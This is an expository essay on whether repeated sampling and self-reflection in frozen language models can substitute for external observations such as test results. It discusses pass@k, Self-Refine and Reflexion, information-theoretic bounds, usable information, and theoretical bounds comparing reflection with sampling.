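# Whether Sampling and Reflection Can Replace External Observation in Language Models

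## Sampling, reflection and observation: what is being compared

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Tokens are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. The probabilities depend on the program's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. In a frozen model, training is over and the weights stay the same however many questions the model answers. The context, which is the text the model works from, does change. It starts as the user's prompt and grows as text is added.

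A frozen model can give better answers if it uses more computation on each question. Researchers call this test-time computation, as distinct from the computation used in training. Most of it is used to generate extra tokens. For example, a model may write out its working before it answers, and this text is called its reasoning trace.

The model can use the extra tokens in three ways. In sampling, it makes several independent attempts at the same question, and the user gets one of them. In reflection, it criticizes and revises work it has already done. In external observation, it consults something outside itself, such as a test run or a search engine, and the result enters the context. Sampling and reflection use only the frozen weights and the prompt, and the term internal compute covers both. The question is whether internal compute can replace external observation, and whether sampling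 or reflection makes better use of a fixed token budget.

### One task, three methods

Software projects label their releases with numbers such as 1.9.0 and 1.10.0, and an installer has to determine which is newer. Suppose a user asks a model to write a function that reports which of two version numbers comes first, and the function is checked with tests the model has not seen. *Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) includes a task of this kind among its fifteen hard coding problems. The ordering rules are public, in SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, but some are easy to get wrong. Version 1.10.0 is later than 1.9.0, although alphabetical order puts it earlier. A pre-release such as 1.0.0-alpha comes before 1.0.0, and 1.0.0-beta.2 comes before 1.0.0-beta.11 because identifiers that consist only of digits are compared as numbers.

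Suppose the model's first draft gets the main numbers right but treats the pre-release labels as plain text. It therefore sorts beta.11 before beta.2, and one hidden test fails.

With sampling, the model starts each attempt from the prompt alone, with no earlier drafts in its context. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) describes this as repeated queries "with no feedback between generations". If the model makes this mistake four times in five, ten attempts will contain about two correct programs, and something still has to pick out a correct one.

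With reflection, the context grows. The procedure that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, introduced has the model write a draft y₀, then asks the same model for feedback fb₀ on it, then asks for a new draft. Later rounds keep the whole history:

y₍ₜ₊₁₎ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

Here M is the model, x the task, p the instruction to revise, and ‖ joins pieces of text end to end. In the version task the feedback might point out that the draft compares labels as text, and the next draft would then repair it. It might also approve the draft. In both cases every word added to the prompt came out of the same weights. (A model that stops halfway through a long reasoning trace, doubts a step and goes back over it is doing much the same thing without the separate calls.)

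With external observation, a program runs the draft against a test and the outcome goes into the context. In the loop that Li and Shi built, the model receives the failing assertion, the input that caused it, and the expected and actual values. For the draft above, that would be the pair beta.2 and beta.11, with "earlier" expected and "later" returned. The model did not write this feedback, but it could have derived it if it knew the rule and traced its own code carefully, so an observation may not tell a model anything it couldn't have worked out itself. In this set-up, the tests that supply the feedback also decide the score, so a programmer who has to rely on tests they wrote themselves gets a weaker signal.

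### From many attempts to one answer

The simplest way to choose among attempts is by vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew forty reasoning traces per question and returned the most frequent final answer, a method they called self-consistency. It raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting requires answers that can match exactly, like numbers or option letters. Two correct version functions will hardly ever match character for character, so the method can't be applied directly to program text.

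In best-of-N, a judge chooses one of the N attempts. The judge may be the model itself, a second model trained to give scores, or a simple statistic such as the average log-probability the model assigned to each attempt's tokens. An oracle is a judge with access to the correct answer or to the tests that determine the score.

Many papers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

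pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten attempts and two correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 53%. A single attempt picked blindly is right 20% of the time. Chen and colleagues themselves read pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance, and they point out that someone using code completion has no such oracle and wants to see one suggestion.

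How much this matters depends on the task. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, sampled 32 attempts per question from a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) used five per question on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

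| Work | Questions, attempts per question | One attempt | One answer chosen without an oracle | Oracle's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | HumanEval (Python), 100 | 37.7% | 44.5% (log-probability) | 77.5% |
| Brown and colleagues | MATH, 100 | – | 40.5% (vote or scoring model) | 82.9% |
| Brown and colleagues | MATH, 10,000 | – | 41.4% (vote or scoring model) | 98.4% |
| Hou | GSM8K, 32 | 20.9% | 45.5% (vote) | 77.2% |
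| *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* | GPQA-Diamond, 5 | 47.6% | 46.0% (vote) | 50.7% |

The GPQA row looks different because all five attempts gave the same letter in 87.5% of cases, so even a perfect judge would have almost nothing to choose between. The MATH rows are at the opposite extreme, where a hundred times as many attempts raised the oracle's score by more than fifteen points but the score of a returned answer by less than one.

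*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) presents a theorem that explains why voting levels off. As attempts accumulate, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including a right answer, but a majority vote settles on the wrong one as the number of attempts grows.

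High pass@k figures call for two further cautions. First, with thousands of draws, a model can get some answers right by luck. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt, reaches 57% with 10,000 attempts, and some of those successes are probably correct final numbers reached through wrong working. Second, pass@k assumes an oracle that can identify a correct attempt. If a proof checker or test suite is available when the model answers, it can fill that role, and a user can achieve the pass@k score in practice. But sampling with an oracle is then not purely internal compute, because the checker's result is an external observation, even though it is used only to select among finished attempts and never enters the model's context.

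The methods also use different amounts of computation, which complicates the comparison. Ten attempts use about ten times as many tokens as one, and a draft with a critique and a revision may use three times as many. In an equal-budget comparison, each method generates the same number of tokens. Li and Shi, for example, set a token limit per task and divide it between the calls that write code and the calls that review it. Counting generated tokens is an imperfect measure because it leaves out the text that a model rereads in every round of reflection and the resources used to run the tests.

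### The self-revision methods of 2023

The dispute goes back to two papers from March 2023. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reported an average gain of about twenty percentage points over a single generation. The gains were large for dialogue and for writing sentences that had to contain up to thirty given words. On mathematics they were at most 0.2 points; in 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose above five points.

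In the other method, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues proposed in *Reflexion* (2023), the model writes a short account of what went wrong in a failed attempt and keeps it in the context for the next one. It reached 91% on HumanEval, against 80% for GPT-4 alone. The programming version also wrote and ran its own unit tests, so it combined reflection with observation, and Shinn and colleagues tested the two separately on fifty hard problems in Rust. The plain model solved 60%, reflection without tests 52%, tests without reflection 60%, and both together 68%. Eight points is only four problems, so the order matters more than the sizes of the differences, but it suggests that the model could not tell good drafts from bad ones by rereading them and made some good ones worse. Others questioned the wider claim within the year, notably Huang, Chen and colleagues in *Large Language Models Cannot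 Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), who objected that some reported gains relied on an oracle to decide when to stop revising, and others on comparisons between methods that used unequal amounts of computation.

### Three reasons for a missing answer

A wrong answer does not show what caused it. The faulty version function, for example, could have three quite different causes.

The model may have all the information it needs but not have carried out the computation. Suppose the prompt includes the full ordering rules, which put beta.2 before beta.11, but the model fails to apply them in its draft. Similarly, a question asking for the product of 4,817 and 3,962 determines the answer, 19,084,954, but the model still has to do the multiplication.

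The model may also have stored a fact and failed to recall it. If a prompt only asks for a function that follows Semantic Versioning, the model may not recall the clause about digits when it writes the code, even though the specification has been public for years and is almost certainly in the training data. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. To test storage separately from recall, they showed thirteen models the source passage up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether the models could complete it. The leading models had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia but could not recall 25–33% of them without a reasoning trace. When models could write one, they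 recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. These proportions would differ with other sources or a looser test, because models are more likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, and a fact counted as recalled only if the model answered correctly in two phrasings and in both directions.

Finally, the model may never have received the information. Many programmers write v1.2.3 for version 1.2.3, although under SemVer the form with the letter is not a semantic version. The company that ordered the function has to decide whether it should strip the v or raise an error, and if the prompt doesn't specify, the model can only guess. Pass@k hides this problem because two attempts, one for each convention, would always give an oracle a correct program to select, while a single returned answer would still be a guess.

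Whether internal compute can replace observation depends on the case. More attempts or more thought can, at least in principle, complete an unfinished computation. They can sometimes recover a stored fact, which a search engine could also supply. They cannot find out what the company wants. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) calls a question compute-limited when the model has enough information but has not extracted or used it, which covers both calculation and recall. It calls a question information-limited when the information available to the model is too weak for extra computation alone to be enough. The label depends on the model and prompt as well as the question. Adding the company's style guide to the prompt makes the problem of the letter v compute-limited.

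### Measuring what is missing

Information theory measures uncertainty about an answer as entropy, in bits. Entropy is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the answer. If eight answers are equally likely, one question cuts them to four, a second to two and a third to one, so the entropy is three bits.

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, as the average drop in entropy. If a test run shows which half of the eight answers contains the right one, four remain, the entropy falls from three bits to two, and the mutual information between the test result and the answer is one bit. If the result would be the same whichever answer is right, the mutual information is zero. Zhao and colleagues use this quantity to state precisely the claim that internal compute adds no observations.

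Entropy does not measure the computation needed to reach an answer. Given the question, the product of 4,817 and 3,962 has zero entropy because only one answer is possible, but a model that has not done the multiplication still cannot state it. Entropy can therefore show that a question is information-limited, but not how much computation a compute-limited question will take.

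## The information argument and its limits

If an answer depends on information that is in neither a frozen model's weights nor its prompt, no amount of sampling or reflection should be able to supply that information. Zhao and colleagues used information theory to prove this as a theorem for frozen models, and Li and Shi used it to explain their experiments. The theorem is correct, but it restricts fewer questions than it first appears to, because it doesn't account for the computation needed to get from a question to its answer.

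### The data-processing inequality

Suppose a clerk copies a thermometer's reading into a logbook, and a newspaper prints a figure based on the logbook. The clerk may misread a digit, and the newspaper may round the figure. If the logbook is the newspaper's only source, the printed figure cannot carry more information about the temperature than the logbook does.

Call the temperature X, the logbook entry Y and the printed figure Z. When Z depends on X only through Y, the three form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z. The data-processing inequality states that in any such chain

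I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information. The proof is short. There are two ways to split up the information that Y and Z jointly carry about X:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The upright bar means "given". Once Y is known, Z adds no information about X, so I(X; Z | Y) is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so I(X; Y | Z) is at least zero, and the inequality follows. The proof holds however sophisticated the processing is, even if it includes random choices, as long as they are unrelated to X.

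### The bound for a frozen model

Zhao and colleagues apply the inequality to questions whose answers follow no pattern, such as an obscure person's birthday. They call a fact arbitrary if every candidate answer is equally likely given the prompt and knowing the answers to other questions doesn't help predict it. They treat the trained model as a random quantity. If the person had been born on another day, the training data and therefore the weights might have been different. The mutual information between the answer and the model measures how much the weights reflect the true date.

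They then define a procedure that uses only internal compute. It sends the model a query, receives a response drawn from the model's probabilities, chooses the next query based on everything so far, and continues for k rounds. It then computes an output from the transcript. This definition covers sampling, reflection and any mixture of them, and it also lets the procedure read the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

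The proof goes through the transcript round by round. Each query depends only on the history, and each response depends only on the model and the query, so the true answer can influence a round only through the model. Multiplying the probabilities of all the rounds shows that the same holds for the whole transcript. The result is the chain

answer → trained model → transcript → output

and applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

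I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

where A is the answer, R the output, T the transcript, M the trained model and c the prompt. The number of rounds does not appear on the right-hand side, so the ceiling is the same for one round and for a million.

Enough samples can show exactly how a model distributes its answers, but that is a fact about the model. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, report that a single model's errors are correlated across repeated samples, across stages of its reasoning and in its evaluation of its own work. When the answer partway through a reasoning trace differs from the final one, their remedy is to have several different models solve the question independently. This outperformed an ordinary full reasoning trace in 12 of 14 combinations of benchmark and model. The other models have their own weights, so they count as an outside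 source under the theorem.

Some researchers describe a model as gaining information while it thinks. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the information gain of a reasoning step as the fall in the entropy of the answer, given the text so far. This entropy measures the model's own uncertainty. A model that moves from an even split between two dates to 99% on one of them cuts its entropy from 1 bit to 0.08, whichever date is right. The model has become more confident, but its output may carry no more information about the truth. For an outside observation, Kim and colleagues define the gain as the mutual information between the observation and the answer, and they note that this gain can be positive even when further internal steps add nothing.

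### From bits to error rates

Fano's inequality turns a limit on information into a limit on accuracy. Let m be the number of equally likely answers and P the probability that the output is wrong. Someone who has seen the output needs at most one more bit to learn whether it is right. If it is wrong, they need at most log₂ m further bits to identify the answer. Their remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + P log₂ m bits. It also equals log₂ m minus the information that the output carries, which is at most I(A; M | c). Putting these together,

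P ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + 1) / log₂ m

With 1,024 equally likely answers, log₂ m is 10. The table compares the bound with an imaginary model that has stored some of the facts perfectly and guesses the rest.

| Information in the model | Minimum error under the bound | Imaginary model | Its actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 90% | has stored none of the facts | 99.9% |
| 4 bits | 50% | has stored 40% of them | 60% |
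| 9 bits | 0% | has stored 90% of them | 10% |

At nine bits the bound does not rule out any error rate. At zero bits it only requires an error rate of at least 90%, although a pure guess among 1,024 answers is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The number of bits also does not determine accuracy. A model that narrows every answer to 64 equally likely candidates also has four bits, but it is wrong 98% of the time. Finally, the formula requires the number of bits as an input but provides no way to measure it in a real model.

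The bound is weaker when some answers are more likely than others. Suppose one of the 1,024 answers has a 90% chance of being right and the others share the remaining 10%. The entropy is then about 1.5 bits, and the version of the bound for uneven odds guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 5%, even for a model with no stored information about the particular case. A model that always gave the most likely answer would be wrong 10% of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not count such questions as strongly information-limited.

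The bound counts "I don't know" as an error, so Zhao and colleagues derive a second bound for false answers alone. The share of questions answered falsely is at least the share the model attempts minus the ceiling on accuracy. With 1,024 possible answers and no information, that ceiling is 10%, so a model that attempts 80% of the questions must answer at least 70% of all questions falsely. If longer reasoning leads a model to attempt more questions without getting more of them right, it gives more false answers.

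### A wrong answer with several explanations

*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) gives an example in which the missing information is easy to see. A teacher asks a pupil to evaluate (−2)², and the pupil answers −4. The pupil may believe that the minus sign stays outside the square, which gives −(2²). The pupil may also have confused squaring with multiplying by two, which gives (−2) × 2. Or the pupil may understand the rule and have made a slip. If the slip has a probability of 20% and each misconception 40%, any diagnosis based on this answer alone will be wrong at least 60% of the time.

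Xu and Yu show that a model's analysis of the mistake, however long, adds zero bits of information about which explanation is true if it uses only the exercise, the pupil's answer and random choices unrelated to the pupil. The analysis can still be useful. A model that had thought only of the misplaced minus sign might discover the other misconception by working through the exercise, and realize that its diagnosis was probably wrong.

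One new question could identify which rule a pupil is using. On (−3)², a pupil who knows the correct rule answers 9, one who misplaces the sign answers −9, and one who multiplies by the exponent answers −6. If pupils are consistent, the answer removes all 1.52 bits of uncertainty. The exercise (−2)³ would provide only 0.97 bits, because the correct rule and the misplaced sign both give −8, so the answer would reveal only whether the pupil multiplies. Finding the better question takes computation, and Xu and Yu propose using an algebra program to check the candidates. Reasoning therefore affects how much information the next observation provides. Their method remains theoretical. They have not tried it in a classroom, and they withdrew their performance tables because the script that produced them had assigned the numbers directly.

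### Why sampling has a different limit

Li and Shi make the argument about artifacts such as programs and slides. The model writes a draft from its weights Θ and the prompt X, and then reviews the draft without running it. The review R can depend on the correct artifact A* only through the weights and the prompt, so

I(A*; R) ≤ I(A*; (Θ, X))

If an instrument examines the draft, its observation E also depends on something outside the model, such as a test suite, a layout engine or a search index. R and E together can carry more information about A* than the weights and the prompt do. Li and Shi use this to explain why reflection levelled off in their coding experiment while methods that used test results kept improving.

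Li and Shi caution in an appendix that the inequality bounds information and does not directly bound the quality a model can achieve, so they treat their measurements as the evidence. This seriously limits the argument for coding tasks. If the prompt contains the full specification, it already carries all the information about what a correct program must do, and the inequality's upper bound is as high as it can be. The model could then, in principle, derive anything a failing test would reveal. The inequality therefore does not establish that the gap between oracle sampling and interaction is "information-theoretic", as Li and Shi call it, for fully specified tasks.

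They treat sampling separately. Without an oracle, the theorem of Zhao and colleagues covers it like any other internal method. In Li and Shi's experiment an oracle chose among the attempts, and the limit then comes from probability: even a perfect judge cannot return a program that the model never wrote. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct, the chance that N attempts include a correct one is

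1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent attempt has a 1/1,000 chance of producing the right program, the chance of at least one success is 1% with ten attempts, 63% with a thousand, and 95% with about 3,000. A larger budget therefore lets sampling find less likely programs. A model with any chance of writing the right program will eventually write it, but the attempts needed may cost more than anyone will pay.

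Feedback can change p. Once a failing test is in the context, the model samples its next draft from a different distribution, so a program that had one chance in a thousand might now have an even chance. A correct self-critique could have the same effect.

### How much an oracle contributes

Oracle best-of-N is not purely internal, because the oracle's choice is an external observation. That choice identifies one of N attempts, so it has an entropy of at most log₂ N bits, and it cannot add more information than that:

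I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c) + log₂ N

The most an oracle can add is 3.3 bits with ten attempts, 6.6 bits with a hundred and 13.3 bits with ten thousand. (An oracle that can also report that every attempt failed has N + 1 possible replies, which makes little difference.)

These numbers look small, but ten bits are enough to identify the right answer among 1,024 equally likely ones. If a model has no information about the answer and guesses at random, a single guess is right 0.1% of the time. A set of 1,024 independent guesses includes the right answer 63% of the time, and an oracle will find it whenever it is there. If the model instead listed each candidate once, the oracle would always find the answer, and all ten bits would have come from the oracle.

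The oracle often adds much less than log₂ N bits. If every attempt gives the same answer, its choice adds no information. It adds most when the attempts disagree and the model has no good way to choose between them. In Li and Shi's comparison, sampling used outside help only to choose among finished programs, whereas the methods that revised their drafts could read the test reports.

A deployed system has to choose among its candidate answers without an oracle. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the chance of a correct final answer as the chance that the pool contains a correct candidate, multiplied by the chance that the system picks a correct one from such a pool. Pass@k measures the first factor.

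Their programming results show how much a system can lose when choosing among its own programs. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 tasks. When the same model also judged its three programs, 376 of the 500 final submissions were correct. A fixed rule that took the program passing the most public examples got 453 right from the same pools, although the judge could run those examples too. Part of the difference arose because the judge sometimes failed to return a usable choice. Falling back on an available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions, for a total of 437. Counting the available bits would not have predicted the remaining gap of 16, because both selectors had access to the same evidence.

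### When the prompt fixes the answer

In arithmetic, unlike the cases so far, the prompt determines the answer, so the product of 4,817 and 3,962 has zero entropy given the prompt. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the theorem of Zhao and colleagues reduces to 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, whether the model outputs the correct answer, 19,084,954, or nonsense. Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on error that is below zero, so it does not rule out any error rate.

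Li and Shi's version reaches the same conclusion in a different way. Their ceiling includes the information in the prompt, and a prompt that determines the answer contains all the information needed to identify it.

Shannon's theory describes a reasoner with unlimited computation. For such a reasoner, the answer 19,084,954 adds no information to the question "What is 4,817 times 3,962?" A language model has to compute the answer. It can write that 4,817 × 4,000 is 19,268,000, that 4,817 × 38 is 183,046, and that the difference is 19,084,954. Each of these results follows from the prompt and so adds no Shannon information, but a model that could not produce the answer in one step may well need all of them.

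The same is true of a chess problem, a comparison of version numbers when the prompt includes the rules, and a proof from stated axioms, including AI systems' proofs of long-open conjectures. In such cases, internal compute adds no information, but it can still turn a wrong answer into a right one. A measure that captures this improvement has to depend on what the reasoner can compute.

### Information for reasoners with limited computation

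Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed such a measure. They start with a set V of prediction rules that an observer is able to use. Each rule assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and its surprise at an outcome is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to that outcome. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when it has X to work from. H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

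I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in cipher. Suppose the message names one of four equally likely ports, and unlimited computation could break the cipher. In Shannon's sense, the message carries two bits about the port even before decryption. For an observer whose rules work only on ordinary language, it provides almost no usable information before decryption and two bits afterwards. Computation has created usable information, though the data-processing inequality rules out creating Shannon information this way. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates the idea as information relative to an observer and makes the same point about decryption.

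A reasoning trace can make information usable, as decryption does. A model that must answer a multiplication problem immediately can extract little usable information about the middle digits of the product from the problem alone. It can extract much more when the partial products are in its context.

The comparison is imperfect because usable information is defined by the best rule in V, while a frozen model is one fixed rule. Xu and colleagues require V to include rules that ignore a misleading input, so usable information is never negative, but a frozen model may not ignore what it has written. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that a related score for single cases can be negative, meaning that the model would have predicted better without the input. A trace with an early mistake could easily be such an input.

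Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and divide information into a random part and a structured part. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and select the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E[log₂ 1/P(X)] is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the selected program, they call this average the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to an observer with that much time. They call the program's length the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can extract.

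A pseudorandom generator shows how far this departs from Shannon's account. It is a fixed program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. If the seed has 256 bits and the output a million, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. Finzi and colleagues prove that for observers limited to polynomial time, roughly the class of computations that count as feasible, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full length of the output. The epiplexity is close to that of a trivial program. The generator has created information, but of a kind that nobody can learn anything from. (The theorem presupposes that secure generators exist, which is widely believed but unproved.)

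Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 steps of a simple rule. The rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. For rule 15, the models soon predicted the outcome well, and there was little more to learn. For rule 30, they made no progress, so the outcome was in effect random to them. For rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same number of steps to run.

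Their larger example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by Shannon's measure the trained program contains almost no new information, yet it plays better than any human. Unlike a frozen model, which keeps only the text in its context, AlphaZero updated its weights as it played. Epiplexity measures what a model can learn from data, but it does not predict whether another sample or a longer trace will answer a particular question. Its main relevance to this debate is that the data-processing inequality seems forceful only because it assumes unlimited computation.

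### Which observations a model could derive for itself

If the prompt and the weights determine what a tool will return, the tool saves the model work. Otherwise it supplies something new.

| Observation | Could unlimited computation derive it from the weights and the prompt? |
|---|---|
| A calculator's result | Yes |
| The value a program returns for a given input | Yes, if the result depends only on the program and the input |
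| The value that a test expects | Only if the weights or the prompt contain the specification |
| A fact found by a search engine | Only if the weights contain the fact |
| A pupil's next answer, or a customer's unstated preference | No |

One test report can combine several of these. In the version-number task, the model could probably work out the order of beta.2 and beta.11 on its own, but a hidden test of v1.2.3 would reveal the company's decision.

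Zhao and colleagues extend their theorem to tools by adding an external source O to the chain. The ceiling becomes I(A; (M, O) | c), which can be higher than I(A; M | c). Extra computation may then help the model use what the tool returned, as Zhao and colleagues found when they gave a model a search engine. A tool can also improve answers without adding Shannon information. For example, using a calculator for a sum does not raise the ceiling, but the ceiling was not what limited the model.

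An external message can be indispensable even when it adds no information in Shannon's sense. A number with several hundred digits determines its prime factors, so a message containing them carries zero bits for a model that already has the number. But for a well-chosen number, the known methods on ordinary computers would take far too long to find the factors. No realistic amount of sampling or reflection would replace the message, although the model could check the factors with a single multiplication.

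### Compute-limited and information-limited questions

These results strengthen the case for Zhao and colleagues' distinction between information-limited and compute-limited questions. The bound applies fully to the first kind but does not rule out improvement on the second.

Many questions require both background knowledge and reasoning. Zhao and colleagues represent them as A = f(c, K), where K is the required knowledge and f is the reasoning that combines it with the prompt c. For example, a physics problem may require a model to recall a principle and then apply it. If the principle is in the weights, more computation may help the model do both. If it is missing, the model cannot apply it, however well it reasons.

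In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues showed how the two limits can interact. They applied rule 30 to a row of 32 cells for four steps and trained a language model to predict the final row from the initial one, with h of the initial cells hidden. The hidden cells could form any of 2^h patterns, and the model's remaining uncertainty settled at h bits, which no further computation could remove. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model had to try every pattern and discard those that did not fit. Hiding cells therefore also increased the computation needed to use the visible ones. Revealing a hidden cell would have reduced both the remaining uncertainty and the computation needed to reach it. The experiment measured computation during training, so its results do not carry over directly to a frozen model, but a model that reasons about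 missing facts by considering every possibility faces the same kind of growth.

"Compute-limited" also covers a wide range of questions, from a multiplication that takes three lines to a factorization that would take longer than the computer's lifetime. Between these extremes, success depends on how many steps a solution needs, how likely the model is to get each one right, and whether it can recognize a mistake before building on it.

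## When reflection should need fewer attempts than sampling, in theory

On a compute-limited question, reflection can need fewer attempts than sampling if the model can work out where a failed attempt went wrong. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) proves that the reduction can be exponential if the model is good enough at finding its own mistakes. The data-processing bound does not rule this out, because the prompt already determines the answer. A simpler model of repeated revision shows how reflection can lose this advantage by also changing correct answers.

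### Twenty steps with two options each

Wolf and colleagues treat a solution as a sequence of n reasoning steps, with at most W possible next steps at each point. A step is a whole move in an argument, such as one substitution in an equation. The frozen model supplies the starting probabilities, or prior:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the steps. Sampling draws complete sequences from this prior. If the model gets each step right with probability at most p, a whole sequence is right with probability at most pⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as solutions get longer.

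Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and at each one the model is equally likely to choose the right option or the wrong one. An independent attempt then has a 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, chance of success.

Now suppose that each failure reveals its first wrong step, and the model never takes that step again. Only 20 wrong steps lead off the correct path, so the model can fail at most 20 times before it succeeds. It fails about 18 times on average if it starts over each time, and 10 times if it keeps the steps before the mistake and continues from there. With 40 steps, the maximum rises to 40 failures, while an independent attempt's chance of success falls to about one in a trillion.

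Reflection should need fewer attempts because it can rule out more sequences after each failure. Learning only that an attempt failed eliminates one sequence out of about a million. If the model also learns that the first step was wrong, it can discard all 524,288 sequences that begin with that step. On average, a pass-or-fail verdict on one attempt provides about 0.00002 bits of information, while the position of the first mistake provides about two bits.

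### The assumptions and the bound

A real model will sometimes identify the wrong step as the mistake, and it may repeat a mistake it has already identified. Wolf and colleagues allow for both. They assume that from any correct partial solution, the model gives the correct next steps a combined probability of at least γ. After a failed attempt, reflection identifies one step as wrong. Once the same first mistake has occurred in at least m_r earlier failures, reflection identifies it with probability at least p_r, and otherwise identifies a later wrong step.

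All earlier attempts stay in the context, and each time reflection names a step, the model becomes less likely to take it:

ℓ(a | x, C, h) = ℓ₀(a | x, h) − η · n(h, a; C)

In this formula, h is a partial solution, a is a possible next step, and C is the context. ℓ₀ is the step's original score on a logarithmic scale, n(h, a; C) is the number of times reflection has named the step, and η sets the size of the penalty. Each time reflection names the step, the penalty multiplies its odds relative to the alternatives by e^(−η). The next attempt may start over or resume from an earlier partial solution that contains no named step.

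Under these assumptions, the model finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − δ within

T = Õ( nW·m_r + (nW / (p_r·η)) · log(1/γ) + (1/p_r²) · log(1/δ) )

attempts, where Õ leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If there is one correct sequence, there are at most nW ways to leave it. The first term allows each of these mistakes to occur m_r times before reflection becomes reliable. The second counts the penalties needed to suppress them all, and the third allows for bad luck. The bound grows polynomially with the number of steps, whereas the number of independent attempts grows exponentially.

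The penalties don't need to be perfect. Wolf and colleagues show that if reflection is right about a step with probability q, the best penalty is η = log(q/(1−q)). For q = 80%, each time reflection names a step as wrong, the penalty divides that step's odds by four. In the 20-step problem, naming every wrong option once would raise the chance of a fully correct attempt from one in a million to about 1%. Naming each one twice would raise it to 30%, and three times to 73%. The same arithmetic explains why γ appears only inside a logarithm. If the model prefers a wrong step to the right one by 999 to 1, five penalties make the two roughly equally likely.

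The procedure needs an oracle to tell correct solutions from failures, because it reflects only on failures and stops at the first correct solution. The comparison with sampling is still fair, since finding the one correct attempt in a million also takes an oracle. But a model without an oracle has to judge its own work, and it may "correct" a solution that was already right. The theorem also counts attempts, not tokens. This hardly matters when sampling would take a million attempts, but it could determine which method is more efficient on a question that the model gets right one time in three.

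### Late errors and misplaced praise

The exponential saving disappears if reflection finds only late mistakes. Suppose that in the 20-step problem, reflection names only wrong steps after the tenth until it has named them all. Wolf and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct first step then stays at its original value for 2^(n/2) rounds, or 1,024 here. The same reasoning applies to each of the first ten steps, so a fresh attempt still has only one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right.

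Between the two extremes, the number of attempts depends on how far past the first mistake reflection flags a step. If this delay is at most Δ steps, the main term of the bound is multiplied by 1 + W + W² + … + W^Δ. With two options per step, a maximum delay of three steps multiplies it by 15, and a maximum of ten multiplies it by 2,047. Even this result requires reflection to move back and flag a wrong step once it has flagged all of that step's continuations.

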